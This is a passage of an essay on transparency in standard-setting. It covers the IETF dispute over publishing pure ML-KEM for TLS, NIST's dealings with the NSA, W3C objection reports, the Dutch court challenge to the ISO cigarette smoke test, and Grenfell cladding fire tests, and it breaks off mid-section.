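In March 2022 Bernstein asked NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA over the post-quantum competition, and in August, when he had not received them, he sued in federal court in Washington. NIST then released papers in instalments. According to Bernstein, they show that NIST's internal post-quantum team included several NSA employees, although NIST had presented the process as open. NIST says it takes advice from the NSA but makes the decisions itself. In October 2023 Bernstein was still pressing for more records.

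NSA involvement does not show that Kyber is flawed. European academics designed much of it in public, and it has no unexplained constants like P and Q. An NSA mathematician might have found a weakness in a competing method. But to judge whether the agency's advice affected the choice, outsiders need to see that advice while the choice is still open. By the time Bernstein sued, NIST had already announced that it would standardise Kyber.

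NISTIR 7977 commits NIST to disclosing comments on drafts. Advice that the NSA gives in a meeting before a draft exists may not count as such a comment, even though it could have more influence. A request for records of that meeting may take a long time, because NIST and the NSA normally both review papers about their joint work. Both agencies can also remove exempt information, so the NSA helps decide what the public learns about its own part in a standard.

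In his 2014 comments on the first draft of NISTIR 7977, Bernstein proposed that NIST record all its communication with the NSA and publish it immediately. The cr.yp.to blog acknowledges that the NSA could still pass messages through third parties, and suggests financial disclosure rules to make this harder. Immediate publication might also stop the NSA from warning NIST about a weakness that the NSA wanted to keep secret from other countries. For such warnings, NIST could immediately publish only that it had received classified advice, which algorithm the advice concerned and whether the advice had changed the text. Cryptographers would then know where to look more closely before the standard was final.

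## The internet standards body that argues in public

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the rules that computers follow to exchange data over the internet. One of its protocols, Transport Layer Security (TLS), encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and argue about the text, and participants do so as individuals rather than in national delegations. The IETF publishes the results for free in a numbered series called RFCs ("requests for comments"), some of which are standards and some informational.

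In 2025 the TLS working group began to argue about whether to publish a specification for using ML-KEM, NIST's standardised version of Kyber, in TLS without an older algorithm as a second layer of protection. Bernstein led the opposition. He had sued NIST to get its papers on the post-quantum competition, but he could read most of the working group's argument the day it happened.

### A record that anyone can read

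RFC 2026, the IETF's main procedural rulebook since 1996, requires each body involved in making standards to keep a public record of that work. The record must include charters, complete minutes, mailing list archives and participants' written contributions. The IETF also posts recordings of its meetings and keeps old drafts online. For example, anyone can still read the March 2013 draft of Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, a guide to IETF decision-making published in 2014.

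RFC 2418, the rulebook for working groups, requires a group to review a decision made in a meeting on its mailing list if members hadn't discussed the matter there or had agreed on something different. Anyone who couldn't attend can then object, and the objection goes into the archive.

### Rough consensus

IETF working groups decide by "rough consensus", and the chair determines whether they have reached it. RFC 2418 gives the chair only loose guidance. The dominant view should prevail, but the chair shouldn't measure dominance by how many messages people send or how long they keep arguing, and agreement among 51 per cent of the group is not enough.

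*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), published as RFC 7282, defines rough consensus more strictly, as the point at which a group has addressed every objection, though not necessarily accommodated them all. Where the group has not accommodated an objection, participants must have understood it and have a good technical reason for going ahead anyway. A group may therefore lack rough consensus when a hundred people like a design but five have pointed out a flaw that nobody has answered. It may still have rough consensus if a hundred newcomers turn up to repeat an objection it has already answered. Because numbers do not settle the question, people at IETF meetings sometimes hum for or against a proposal, which lets the chair hear roughly how strong each side is but not count its supporters.

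*Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) disputed that this was how the IETF worked, calling Resnick's draft a set of "fundamental enhancements" to existing practice rather than a clarification. RFC 7282 is also only informational, so it doesn't replace RFC 2418. A chair with 30 supporters and 10 objectors can therefore judge consensus by the size of the majority or by whether anyone has answered the objections, and the two tests may give different results.

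Anyone with an ISO ballot result can check whether a draft passed, because the thresholds are fixed. An IETF decision is harder to check because it depends on which objections the chair regarded as answered, and why. A reader can go through 200 messages and learn what every participant thought without finding that out, because only the chair knows it. The chair's brief announcement of the result is therefore the key document, but RFC 2026 doesn't list a statement of reasons among the things the record must contain, so a chair can write "we have consensus" and leave a complete archive that doesn't explain the decision.

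### The ladder of appeals

Any participant can appeal, whereas at ISO only national bodies can. Under RFC 2026, a participant may argue that the working group didn't properly consider their views, or that it made a technical choice bad enough to endanger its work. The appeal goes up one step at a time:

1. The objector discusses the matter with the chairs, who may involve the whole group.
2. If that fails, the objector takes it to the area director, who manages a field such as security and "shall attempt to resolve the dispute".
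3. The next step is the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up mostly of the area directors. It reviews the case in whatever way it chooses.
4. The objector can then go to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which can annul a steering group decision and send it back, but cannot make a new decision in the steering group's place.
5. The last step is the board of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation. It hears only complaints that the procedures themselves are inadequate to protect participants' rights.

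Objectors have two months to appeal after a decision becomes public. The IAB's statement on submitting appeals says that an appeal to the IAB must identify the decision, the grounds and the remedy sought, and must contain all the necessary details in its own text. RFC 2026 lets the people deciding an appeal define their own procedure and sets no fixed deadline for their answer.

### The arguments about ML-KEM

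A hybrid connection runs ML-KEM and an elliptic curve algorithm side by side and derives the encryption key from both. A future quantum computer could break the elliptic curve part, and someone might discover a weakness in ML-KEM, but an attacker needs to break both to read the traffic.

Opponents of using ML-KEM alone argued that keeping an elliptic curve algorithm alongside it adds little overhead and protects against a real risk. Bernstein (2026), in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, described an experiment that encrypted tens of millions of TLS connections with both SIKE and an elliptic curve algorithm. Researchers later broke SIKE, but the elliptic curve algorithm still protected those connections from attackers with ordinary computers. By his count, researchers have broken 48 per cent of the 69 submissions in the first round of NIST's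 competition. Spies can also record traffic now and decrypt it later, so a weakness found in ten years would expose any recorded traffic that only ML-KEM had protected. *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026), a post on Bernstein's blog, cr.yp.to, reports that Roberto Avanzi, one of ML-KEM's designers, wouldn't trust it exclusively either.

Supporters meant to keep the hybrid. Huitema (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, pointed out that the working group had already approved a hybrid as a recommended standard. The specification for ML-KEM alone would be informational, and the official registry of TLS algorithms would list it with an "N" in the "Recommended" column. Dukhovni (2026), in the same thread, saw it as a stable description for people who had already chosen to use ML-KEM this way. Some government purchasing rules call for ML-KEM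 alone, products already support it, and the standards bodies for Wi-Fi and mobile networks wanted a text to refer to. If large quantum computers are built, the hybrid's elliptic curve part will add little except code to maintain, and everyone who adopted the hybrid may have to switch again.

Nobody in the dispute claimed to know how to break ML-KEM. The opponents worried that it might have an undiscovered flaw, and the supporters thought users could decide how much weight to give that risk. The argument over consensus was hard to resolve partly because no experiment could show which side was right.

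### Two hundred days to get an answer

One of the group's three chairs, Deirdre Connolly, had written the draft and recused herself. On 1 April 2025 the other two, Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, asked whether the group should adopt it as an official project. On 15 April Turner announced that the group seemed to have consensus. The same day, Bernstein objected in *WG Adoption Call for ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* that the message didn't explain how the chairs had reached this conclusion.

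Adrian (2025) replied in the same thread that rough consensus doesn't require unanimity, and suggested that Bernstein wanted a veto. Adrian was right about the rule, but Bernstein had also asked for a reason. The area director, Paul Wouters, wrote on 16 April that the 67 responses clearly showed consensus.

The chairs stood by their decision, and in June Bernstein complained to the area directors. Wouters declined to process the complaint. He objected to Bernstein's email filter, which asked unknown senders to agree to a possible charge of $250, and to a paragraph in which Bernstein refused to let the IETF publish modified versions of his text. The steering group (IESG) considered both objections in October, in its reply to *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025). It found that the paragraph was a valid reason to refuse a complaint, but the filter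 was not. It denied the appeal without considering whether there had been consensus, and gave Bernstein 14 days to file again.

Bernstein removed the paragraph and refiled. Wouters rejected the new version because it didn't follow a steering group statement on the format of appeals. That statement was dated 1 October, the same day as the denial, and Bernstein says he could find no announcement of it before he refiled. He rewrote the complaint, Wouters rejected it again, and Bernstein went back to the steering group. This time the group identified the underlying question, whether the chairs had appropriately called rough consensus, and asked Wouters to answer it (IESG, 2025).

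He did so on 1 November, 200 days after the chairs' announcement. Bernstein caused some of the delay, since he could have dropped the paragraph in June. But the steering group could also have picked out the question in August.

Wouters's answer was far more useful than the original announcement. He listed every participant by name, with 23 in favour, six against and one undecided. He also grouped the objections and replied to each group. For example, some people feared that an RFC would look like an endorsement, and he replied that without one the IETF could not publish its warnings where programmers would see them. He was less convincing on the main objection. Opponents wanted a second layer in case ML-KEM had undiscovered flaws, and his reply that nobody knew of a basic flaw did not address that concern.

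Bernstein complained, fairly, that Wouters never defined rough consensus. The chairs had a comfortable majority of 23 people to six, but under RFC 7282 that matters less than whether anyone had answered the six people's objections. Wouters gave both a count and an assessment of the arguments without saying which was decisive. Two other people had made the decision in April, and Wouters was explaining it in November, so his reasons were not necessarily theirs.

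### What the higher bodies decided

Bernstein also objected to the leadership discussing his complaints in private. The steering group replied that its rules allow this so that members can speak frankly and change their minds, provided that "decisions and their justification" are public. IAB (2025) found no violation either, and invited him to propose a different policy.

In January 2026 he asked the steering group to rule on the consensus itself, and it declined to overturn the chairs' finding. He appealed to the IAB in April. The IAB denied the appeal on 30 June, but noted that the area director's first account of the adoption call "did not accurately describe the record". It presumably meant the figure of 67 responses, since Wouters later found only 30 participants. Opponents quoted this criticism so often that the IAB issued a clarification, saying it had not found bad faith or decided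 that consensus was absent. *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Wouters, 2026) reproduces the clarification in full.

It had found only that the chairs had stayed within the discretion RFC 2418 gives them, which is a much easier test for them to pass. Courts often review officials' judgements in a similar way, but they usually insist on seeing the reasons. Without the chairs' reasons, an appeal body can do little more than ask whether the result was a possible one.

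### Three calls to publish

While the appeals continued, the chairs issued a "last call", which asks the group whether a draft is ready to publish. They had to repeat it twice.

| Call | Dates | Reported numbers | What the chairs did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 1–15 April 2025 | 23 for, 6 against, 1 undecided | Declared consensus |
| First last call | 5–26 November 2025 | No official count | Found no consensus to publish the draft as it was |
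| Second last call | February 2026 | 22 to 21 against, by an opponent's count | Called again |
| Third last call | 24 June–8 July 2026 | 82 against, by Bernstein's count | Declared rough consensus |

Lee (2026), who was urging people to join the opposition, gives the count for the second call in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*. During that call, the cryptographer Kobeissi (2026) asked the chairs to record a "blocking objection", and Adrian replied that rough consensus is "not veto-based". Under RFC 7282, an objector has no veto but can expect the group to answer the objection.

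By the summer, both sides were recruiting. Bernstein had called for volunteers. He counted six NSA employees among the supporters in the third call, including one who had never posted to the list before. Gutmann (2026), in the same thread as Lee, accused both sides of trying to stack the vote and thought the IETF was voting, whatever it called the process. The chairs had asked people to say whether they supported publication and to refrain from further discussion, so participants understandably thought their numbers would count.

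RFC 7282 describes how to deal with a crowd like this. The chairs could have listed the main objections and explained how the group had answered each one, however many people repeated it. On 19 July Salowey wrote that raw numbers don't establish rough consensus, but also that "roughly 7/10" of the existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise favoured publication. The chairs didn't publish whom they had included, so nobody could check the figure.

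Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the numbers and the method. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Salowey replied on 20 July that the emails were public, that no specific threshold defined rough consensus, and that the chairs did "not intend to release any further detailed analysis". The chairs may have had a decent motive, since a list of participants who lacked expertise would have insulted people and started an argument about every name on it. But they could have explained, without ranking anybody, why they considered the objections answered.

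Ivezic, a security consultant, thought publication was defensible and criticised only the counting. That seems about right. The supporters had a reasonable case, but the chairs defended their decision with a count, which RFC 7282 tells chairs not to rely on, and then withheld the details.

### Changes that a reader can trace

The chairs handled some smaller objections much better. Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that ML-KEM reveals raw output from one computer's random number generator to the computer at the other end. With a generator like Dual_EC_DRBG, this could help an attacker. Version 9 of the draft, posted on 20 July, added a warning about this and cited research on Dual_EC_DRBG in TLS. Anyone can trace the change from the objection to the new text.

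The same version added the official definition of "N" in the "Recommended" column, which is that the IETF has not evaluated the item and takes no position on whether it is suitable. According to cr.yp.to, the chairs had argued that the "N" clearly showed the group's preference for hybrids. The definition expresses no preference, so a reader can see one only by noticing that the hybrid has a "Y". Tanja Lange, another cryptographer who opposed publication, expected many people to see an RFC and look no further.

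Another change is the removal of the "Motivation" section, which was in version 7 but is not in version 11, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026). Version 11 tells implementers to weigh their own constraints when choosing between ML-KEM alone and a hybrid, and acknowledges that a hybrid stays secure as long as one of its parts does. Comparing the versions shows that the section was removed, but a reader who wants to know why has to search the mailing list and hope that someone mentioned it.

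The steering group opened a final call for comments to the whole IETF on 30 July, with a deadline of 13 August. Melnikov, the volunteer who reviewed the draft for the security area, had no concerns. But he explained in *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review* that he was not a cryptographer, had not followed the group's discussion, and did not think it was a reviewer's job to judge its consensus. By October the draft was in the RFC Editor's queue, where documents go after the steering group approves them. The RFC will carry the usual statement that it represents the consensus of the IETF community.

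### What the archive could prove

Bernstein could prove several points by linking to public messages. The April 2025 announcement gave no basis for finding consensus. The first account of the responses was wrong, as the IAB agreed. For 200 days, nobody with authority over his appeal fully answered its substance. In the third last call, the chairs asked for statements of support or opposition and later denied that they had held a vote. At JTC 21, an outsider could not have established any of this, and a participant with the evidence might not have been free to publish it.

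Even a simple count remained in dispute, though. Bernstein wrote that fewer than half of the people who spoke up in the third call supported publication, while Ivezic, describing the same public emails, reported that more people supported it than opposed it. The difference may come from how each of them counted conditional support, late messages or people who had commented earlier. An official list like the one Wouters made in November 2025 would at least have let people argue about specific names.

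The archive is also limited to what moderators let through. The chairs restricted Bernstein's posting for 30 days in October 2025, citing disruptive behaviour. Salz (2026), writing in Lee's thread, blamed a later restriction on Bernstein's refusal to follow the list's rules. Salz had opposed adopting the draft, so he was not simply taking the supporters' side. Bernstein also mentions reports that the chairs blocked other people's objections, but gives no details that a reader could check.

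The archive was least useful for finding out about participants' interests. Participants speak as individuals, and an email address may show who employs them but not who their employer's customers are. Bernstein pieced together that nine of the steering group's 14 members had links to the NSA, US defence funding or companies that sell to the US military. One of the nine was Deb Cooley, a former NSA employee who took over from Wouters as the area director responsible for the draft. An objector who challenged the third call would have to go to her first. These links are a good reason to require fuller declarations of interest, but they don't show why anybody took a particular view, since an engineer at a company with a defence contract may simply think that ML-KEM is safe.

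### A council that has to give reasons

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardises the technology of web pages, has a stricter rule. A participant who can't accept a decision can register a formal objection. Since 2023, objections that W3C staff can't settle by discussion have gone to a council drawn from the chief executive and two senior committees. The council deliberates in confidence, much like the IETF's steering group, but it must publish a report explaining why it upheld or overruled each objection. The explanation should address every argument the objector made. The report must also name the people who took part in the decision and include any minority opinion.

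Before the council took over, W3C's director decided such cases and sometimes published similar reports. In June 2022 he ruled on objections from Google, Apple and Mozilla to a standard for decentralised identifiers, which are names that people can control without a central registry. The standard defined a common format for the identifiers but relied on separate "methods" to make them work. More than a hundred methods already existed, and the objectors doubted that products using different ones would be compatible. Mozilla also objected to methods that relied on blockchains that use a lot of energy.

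The director set out these arguments in his report and overruled them. He concluded that developers should be able to build on the common format while they looked for agreement on methods, and he wanted the working group to deliver standard methods in its next phase. The decision took most of a year, so written reasons don't guarantee a quick answer. But the objectors could see how he had weighed their arguments and later check whether the group had produced the methods.

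The TLS chairs could have done the same in a page or two in July 2026. They would have needed to explain why the group thought users should be free to give up a second layer that adds little overhead, and what it would do about buyers who mistake an RFC for an endorsement. Bernstein would probably have appealed anyway, but the IAB would then have had the chairs' own reasons to review.

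## The cigarette test that was taken to court

A Dutch foundation challenged the EU's test for cigarette smoke and lost in October 2026, after eight years, even though the Dutch health ministry agreed that the test gave misleading results. A public laboratory had already measured what was wrong with the test before the challenge, whereas no experiment could settle the dispute over ML-KEM.

The test comes from the EU's Tobacco Products Directive of 2014. Article 3 limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. Article 4 requires laboratories to measure these amounts with ISO standards 4387, 10315 and 8454, and to check the accuracy of the results with ISO 8243. Unlike the AI Act, the directive names its standards in its own text.

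### How the machine smokes

A smoking machine draws on a lit cigarette in puffs of a fixed size, at fixed intervals, until the cigarette burns down to a set length. In *Evaluation of an online, real-time, soft-photon ionisation time-of-flight mass spectrometer*, a laboratory study that used the ISO settings, puffing stopped 3 millimetres from the paper around the filter. The smoke passes through a pad that traps the particles. The laboratory weighs the pad, subtracts the water and nicotine, and counts the rest as tar. Carbon monoxide, a gas, passes through the pad, so the laboratory measures it separately.

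Manufacturers put tiny holes in many cigarette filters, so each puff draws in clean air along with the smoke. The ISO machine leaves these holes open, but a smoker's lips and fingers cover most of them. The Canadian Intense method is based on the assumption that smokers cover every hole, and its machine also takes bigger puffs more often. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* gives the settings for the ordinary ISO method and for ISO's later "Intense" version, which uses the Canadian settings.

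| Setting | ISO method in the directive | Canadian Intense |
|---|---|---|
| Puff volume | 35 ml | 55 ml |
| Puff duration | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Interval between puffs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Holes in the filter | Open | Completely blocked |

If 80 per cent of each puff comes in through the holes with the ISO settings, the machine draws only 7 millilitres a minute through the burning tobacco, compared with 110 with the Canadian settings. The ratio for a whole cigarette will be different, partly because the cigarette burns down sooner when the machine puffs harder, but a manufacturer can clearly lower the ISO reading a great deal by adding holes.

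### What the Dutch institute found

In October 2017 the Dutch deputy health minister, Martin van Rijn, asked the European Commission for a new method, according to DutchNews.nl (2017). He thought the existing one greatly underestimated what people inhale. He also asked the National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM) to compare the two methods.

RIVM tested 100 brands with Canadian Intense and published the results in June 2018. Every brand gave at least twice the levels that its manufacturer had declared using the ISO method, and RIVM found that some gave more than 20 times as much. The gap was largest for cigarettes with low ISO readings, which RIVM put down mainly to ventilation. RIVM (2023) lists the results by brand, including these four, in milligrams per cigarette:

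| Brand | Tar, declared | Tar, measured | Nicotine, declared | Nicotine, measured | CO, declared | CO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Prime | 1.0 | 26.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 40.0 |
| Karelia I | 1.0 | 9.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 9.3 |
| American Spirit Orange | 3.0 | 20.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 18.4 |
| Kent Surround Menthol | 4.0 | 25.0 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 30.8 |

These results also suggest that the ISO method compares brands badly. Marlboro Prime and Karelia I have the same declared tar, yet one produced nearly three times as much as the other on the Canadian settings. American Spirit Orange has three times the declared tar of Marlboro Prime but produced less tar than it on those settings. This weakens one defence of the method, which is that no machine can imitate every smoker, so the test is only meant to compare brands. The US Federal Trade Commission said much the same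 in 1967, when it adopted a test with the same puff volume, duration and interval.

The largest ratios need to be read with care, because RIVM changed both how the machine puffed and whether the ventilation holes were open, and compared its own measurements with the manufacturers' figures. Canadian Intense also blocks every hole, which many smokers don't do. TabakNee, a website run by the foundation that brought the case, puts the average excess in actual use at two to three times, far below the 26 times for Marlboro Prime. But even doubling a reading of 6 milligrams would put a cigarette over the legal limit.

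DutchNews.nl's *Tar, nicotine in cigarettes far exceed official test results* (2018) reported that only one of the 100 brands stayed within the limits on the Canadian settings. It was presumably Karelia I, whose three figures are all just low enough. RIVM later used a similar method from the World Health Organization (WHO) to test every filter cigarette sold in the Netherlands. RIVM's *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023) gives levels up to 15 times higher than with the ISO method. Three brands were within the nicotine limit, and none met the limits for tar or carbon monoxide.

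### Company papers in place of a committee record

ISO's tobacco committee, TC 126, wrote the standards that the directive names. According to NL Times, RIVM described the committee behind the method as "largely influenced" by the tobacco industry. An outsider could not have learned much about that influence from the standards, which give the puff volume but not who proposed it or why.

In the 1990s, lawsuits in the United States forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal papers, which later went online. Stella Bialous and Derek Yach searched them for a 2001 study, *Whose standard is it, anyway?* They found that the industry influenced ISO standards through CORESTA, a research association whose members include the big tobacco companies. CORESTA played a major part in producing the scientific evidence and proposing texts that ISO turned into standards, including those for tar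 and nicotine. Bialous and Yach concluded that the standards were not an adequate basis for regulation and urged health groups to join the standards committees.

Internal papers can be far more candid than a standards committee's minutes. For example, *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* uses them to describe a different body, which the heads of seven tobacco companies set up in 1977–78. Its members agreed to "hold the line on admissions" to their governments about smoking and health.

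But the papers are a poor substitute for a decision record. They show what companies wanted and sent to the committee, but the other members may have had their own reasons for agreeing. The holes may also have been left open for a fairly innocent reason: the puff settings are older than the widespread use of ventilated filters, and a committee may have kept them so that new results would be comparable with old ones. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need to know whether anyone at ISO had proposed blocking the holes and what answer they got.

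The foundation told the Dutch court about a similar standard that was written without the industry. A WHO network of about 40 laboratories developed its own version of the Canadian method and adopted it in 2012. By the foundation's account, ISO started on its version soon after hearing of the WHO's plans, and finished it in 2018 as ISO 20778. The two versions are broadly the same, so the industry's presence at ISO did not prevent a stricter method in the end, but the directive still refers to the old method.

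### The challenge and the ruling of 2022

In the summer of 2018, the foundation, Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd (Youth Smoking Prevention), and 14 other parties wrote to the Dutch product safety authority, the NVWA. The other parties included a hospital, several doctors' associations, a federation of cancer patients' organisations and the city of Amsterdam. The group asked the NVWA to take filter cigarettes off the market if they exceeded the limits when smoked as intended. The directive defines "emissions" as substances released when a product is used as intended, and the challengers argued that intended use includes covering the holes in the filter.

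The NVWA refused because Article 4 allowed no other method and the cigarettes passed the prescribed one. The challengers went to the District Court in Rotterdam, which sent questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court's *Filter cigarettes* (2022) summarises the judgment of 22 February 2022 in case C-160/20.

The Court agreed with the NVWA that Article 4 is mandatory. It then considered three reasons why the article might be invalid:

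- **The industry helped to write the standards.** The WHO's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests. The Court read this as a ban on influence by those interests, and not on all participation. The "mere fact" that the industry took part at ISO therefore didn't make Article 4 invalid.
- **The method doesn't protect health.** The Court judges a law on the information that the legislature had when it adopted it. The studies that the Rotterdam court had mentioned were all later than 3 April 2014, the date of the directive, so the Court did not take them into account.
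- **People can't freely read the standards.** The Court held that the legislature may refer to ISO standards without publishing them in the Official Journal. Article 4 remained valid on this ground too.

But the Court added that a standard which EU law makes mandatory binds the general public only if it appears in the Official Journal. An unpublished standard still binds companies, because they can get the official text from their national standards body. If Article 4 did not bind an individual, the method would have to be suitable for measuring what a cigarette releases when someone smokes it as intended. The national court had to decide whether the existing method was suitable.

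The Court upheld the article that requires the ISO method, but its judgment left the foundation a way to argue that the method could not be used against the foundation itself. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that the foundation's lawyer, Phon van den Biesen, thought the Court had in effect discarded the method, but that reading was optimistic.

### Victory in Rotterdam

Rechtbank Rotterdam (2022), the District Court's judgment of 4 November, first ruled on who could bring the case. Only the foundation had a direct interest, because preventing smoking was its stated purpose. The doctors and the cancer patients' federation did not qualify, and neither did Amsterdam's city executive, whose legal duties on public health were too general.

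The tobacco manufacturers' association argued that Article 4 places duties on companies and none on the foundation, so nobody was applying the standards against the foundation. The judges replied that the limits also give the public a right to protection, and that the NVWA had used the unpublished standards to deny the foundation that right. On this reading, the NVWA could not rely on Article 4 when it answered the foundation, even though the article still bound the manufacturers.

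The judges then looked at the method itself. Nobody disputed that the ISO machine leaves the holes open, and the judges found that manufacturers had deliberately taken advantage of this. They concluded that the method did not measure emissions during intended use. They would not choose a replacement because they saw that as the Commission's job. But until there was one, nobody could establish that any filter cigarette met the limits, so selling them was unlawful. They gave the NVWA six weeks to make a new decision that led to enforcement.

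The result was drastic, and cigarette companies suffered for the EU's failure to publish four standards. The judges acknowledged the damage to legal certainty but thought it followed from the Court of Justice's ruling.

### Defeat on appeal

The manufacturers, the NVWA, the ministry and the foundation all appealed to the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases. In 2024 the tribunal asked the Court of Justice whether it mattered that the foundation had read the standards.

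The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) describes the judgment of 21 April 2026 in case C-155/24. The court ruled that the foundation could not insist on another method merely because the Official Journal hadn't published this one, since all the parties had had access to the official text. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) explains that the standards can be viewed in the library of NEN, the Dutch standards body, and that the foundation had consulted them for the case.

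The manufacturers had made a similar argument in Rotterdam, where the judges called it untenable. The judges pointed out that an organisation learns what a standard contains by going to court about it, so bringing the case would cause it to fail. This is a strong objection. TabakNee suggests that someone who hasn't seen the standards might have more success, but it would be odd if challengers had to avoid reading the test they were challenging.

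The Court did improve access for everyone else. Relying on the rule of law, as *Public.Resource.Org* had, the *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) held that people must be able to consult the standards under a system that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The EU must pay for this. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that the Court had again not ruled on copyright. Once the EU provides free access, though, nobody can use the foundation's argument about publication.

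The tribunal gave its final ruling on 13 October 2026, as Nieuws.nl's *College wijst strengere meetmethode sjoemelsigaretten af* (2026) reported. The tribunal annulled the Rotterdam judgment and held that the order to enforce had been wrong. The ruling cannot be appealed, according to Blik op Nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten*.

### Which arguments needed the committee's reasons

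The foundation could show from measurements alone that the ISO method underestimates what smokers inhale. For these measurements, RIVM needed a smoking machine, tape and the published settings. The committee's minutes would have added little, because neither the NVWA nor the ministry defended the method on scientific grounds.

Measurements alone could also support a complaint about enforcement under the existing method. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that some cigarettes that year exceeded the tar limit by almost 30 per cent even with the holes open. The NVWA fined nobody and cited a 20 per cent margin of error, which doesn't explain why it tolerated an excess of nearly 30 per cent. The foundation thought even 20 per cent was far too generous, which a laboratory could test by measuring how much results vary.

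The argument about the industry's role fell short because the Rotterdam court had told the Court of Justice only that the industry took part. The challengers would have had to connect the industry's interests to a particular choice, such as leaving the holes open. If TC 126 had recorded the alternatives and objections, the challengers could have looked for that connection in the record. They would have had to infer it from company papers, and a judge might reasonably have wanted more evidence.

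The committee's reasons could also have helped the challengers' health argument. RIVM's 2018 results came four years too late for the Court, but the WHO network had adopted its stricter method two years before the directive. A record from before 2014 showing that the committee had considered blocking the holes, and why it didn't, would have been early enough for the Court to consider. The Court would then have had to look at the evidence, though the challengers might well have lost on this point too. They would still have had to show that the legislature had this information, and the Court gives the legislature wide discretion on technical questions.

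The manufacturers' best argument relied on the reasons for the limits, which the committee couldn't have supplied. They said that the limits depended on the test method, so it makes no sense to apply the 10-milligram limit to a test that gives much higher readings. The Commission had supported them in 2020, telling the Court of Justice that the limits assumed the ISO method and might have been different with another one. This is plausible, since otherwise the legislature would have unknowingly banned almost every filter cigarette. But the Commission gave this explanation during a lawsuit, six years after the directive, and the EU had first adopted the same limits in 2001.

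The remedy depends on which of two purposes the legislature had for the limit. If it meant that no smoker should get more than 10 milligrams of tar from a cigarette, manufacturers should have to change their cigarettes. If it wanted only to exclude the brands with the highest machine readings, a new method would need a higher limit. More cigarette testing by RIVM can't show which purpose the legislature had.

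The Commission will face this question if it changes the method. Article 4 allows it to do so when scientific developments or internationally agreed standards make it necessary, and ISO has had a stricter standard since 2018. But the directive lets the Commission only lower the limits. Changing the method alone would take nearly every filter cigarette off the market, which may be why the foundation now expects the change to come with a revision of the whole directive.

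## The cladding fire tests examined after Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The British public inquiry that followed could order officials and companies to hand over their files and answer questions under oath. The people who challenged the cigarette test in court had no way to make the people who wrote it explain themselves.

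In its first phase, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the flames spread so quickly mainly because of the panels on the outside of the building. The panels were made of aluminium composite material (ACM), with two thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In the Inquiry's final report, Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan (2024) examined how official guidance had come to accept such panels on tall buildings, and why nobody changed the guidance after a government-funded test in 2001 had shown the danger.

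### A small test and a large one

The Building Regulations for England require a building's outside walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, but do not specify how. The government describes ways to comply in its guidance, Approved Document B. Builders who follow the guidance can use that as evidence that they obeyed the law, so many in the industry treated it as a set of rules. It worked much like a harmonised standard, except that a government department wrote it and could change it.

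From 2006, the guidance offered two routes for a wall more than 18 metres high. A builder could use outer panels with a "Class 0" surface (or a European alternative) and follow further advice, mainly on insulation. Or the builder could have the whole wall system tested to a British Standard, BS 8414, and judged against criteria in a separate document, BR 135.

| | Class 0 | BS 8414 with BR 135 |
|---|---|---|
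| Sample | Small flat pieces of one product | A complete wall system at least 8 metres high |
| Heat | Gas and electric heaters in one test; a hot panel and a pilot flame in the other | A timber fire in an opening at the base |
| Duration | 20 minutes and 10 minutes | 30 minutes of fire, then up to 30 minutes of observation |
| Main measurement | Heat the product gives off; distance flames travel along its surface | Temperature 5 metres above the opening |
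| Failure | Too much heat, or flames that travel too far | A rise of more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within 15 minutes |

The two Class 0 tests were meant for the linings of indoor walls and ceilings, and show how a surface behaves early in a fire in a room. The equipment covers the edges of the sample. An ACM panel can therefore do well, because the aluminium shields the plastic, which may melt and flow away without igniting. (A product could also qualify without these tests if it consisted of materials that hardly burn.)

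The BS 8414 fire imitates flames coming out of a window, so it is much closer to what happens on a tower. But BR 135 sets no limit on falling panels or burning debris, and a pass applies only to the exact system tested, which the customer designs. In 2014 Celotex, which made the main insulation later used on Grenfell Tower, passed the test with fire-resistant boards placed at critical points. The laboratory did not mention the boards in its report, and Celotex advertised the insulation as acceptable for buildings above 18 metres.

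That laboratory belonged to the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which the government had privatised in 1997. BRE had also developed the test and written BR 135. At the time of the Grenfell fire, no other British laboratory was accredited to carry out the test.

### Where the pass mark came from

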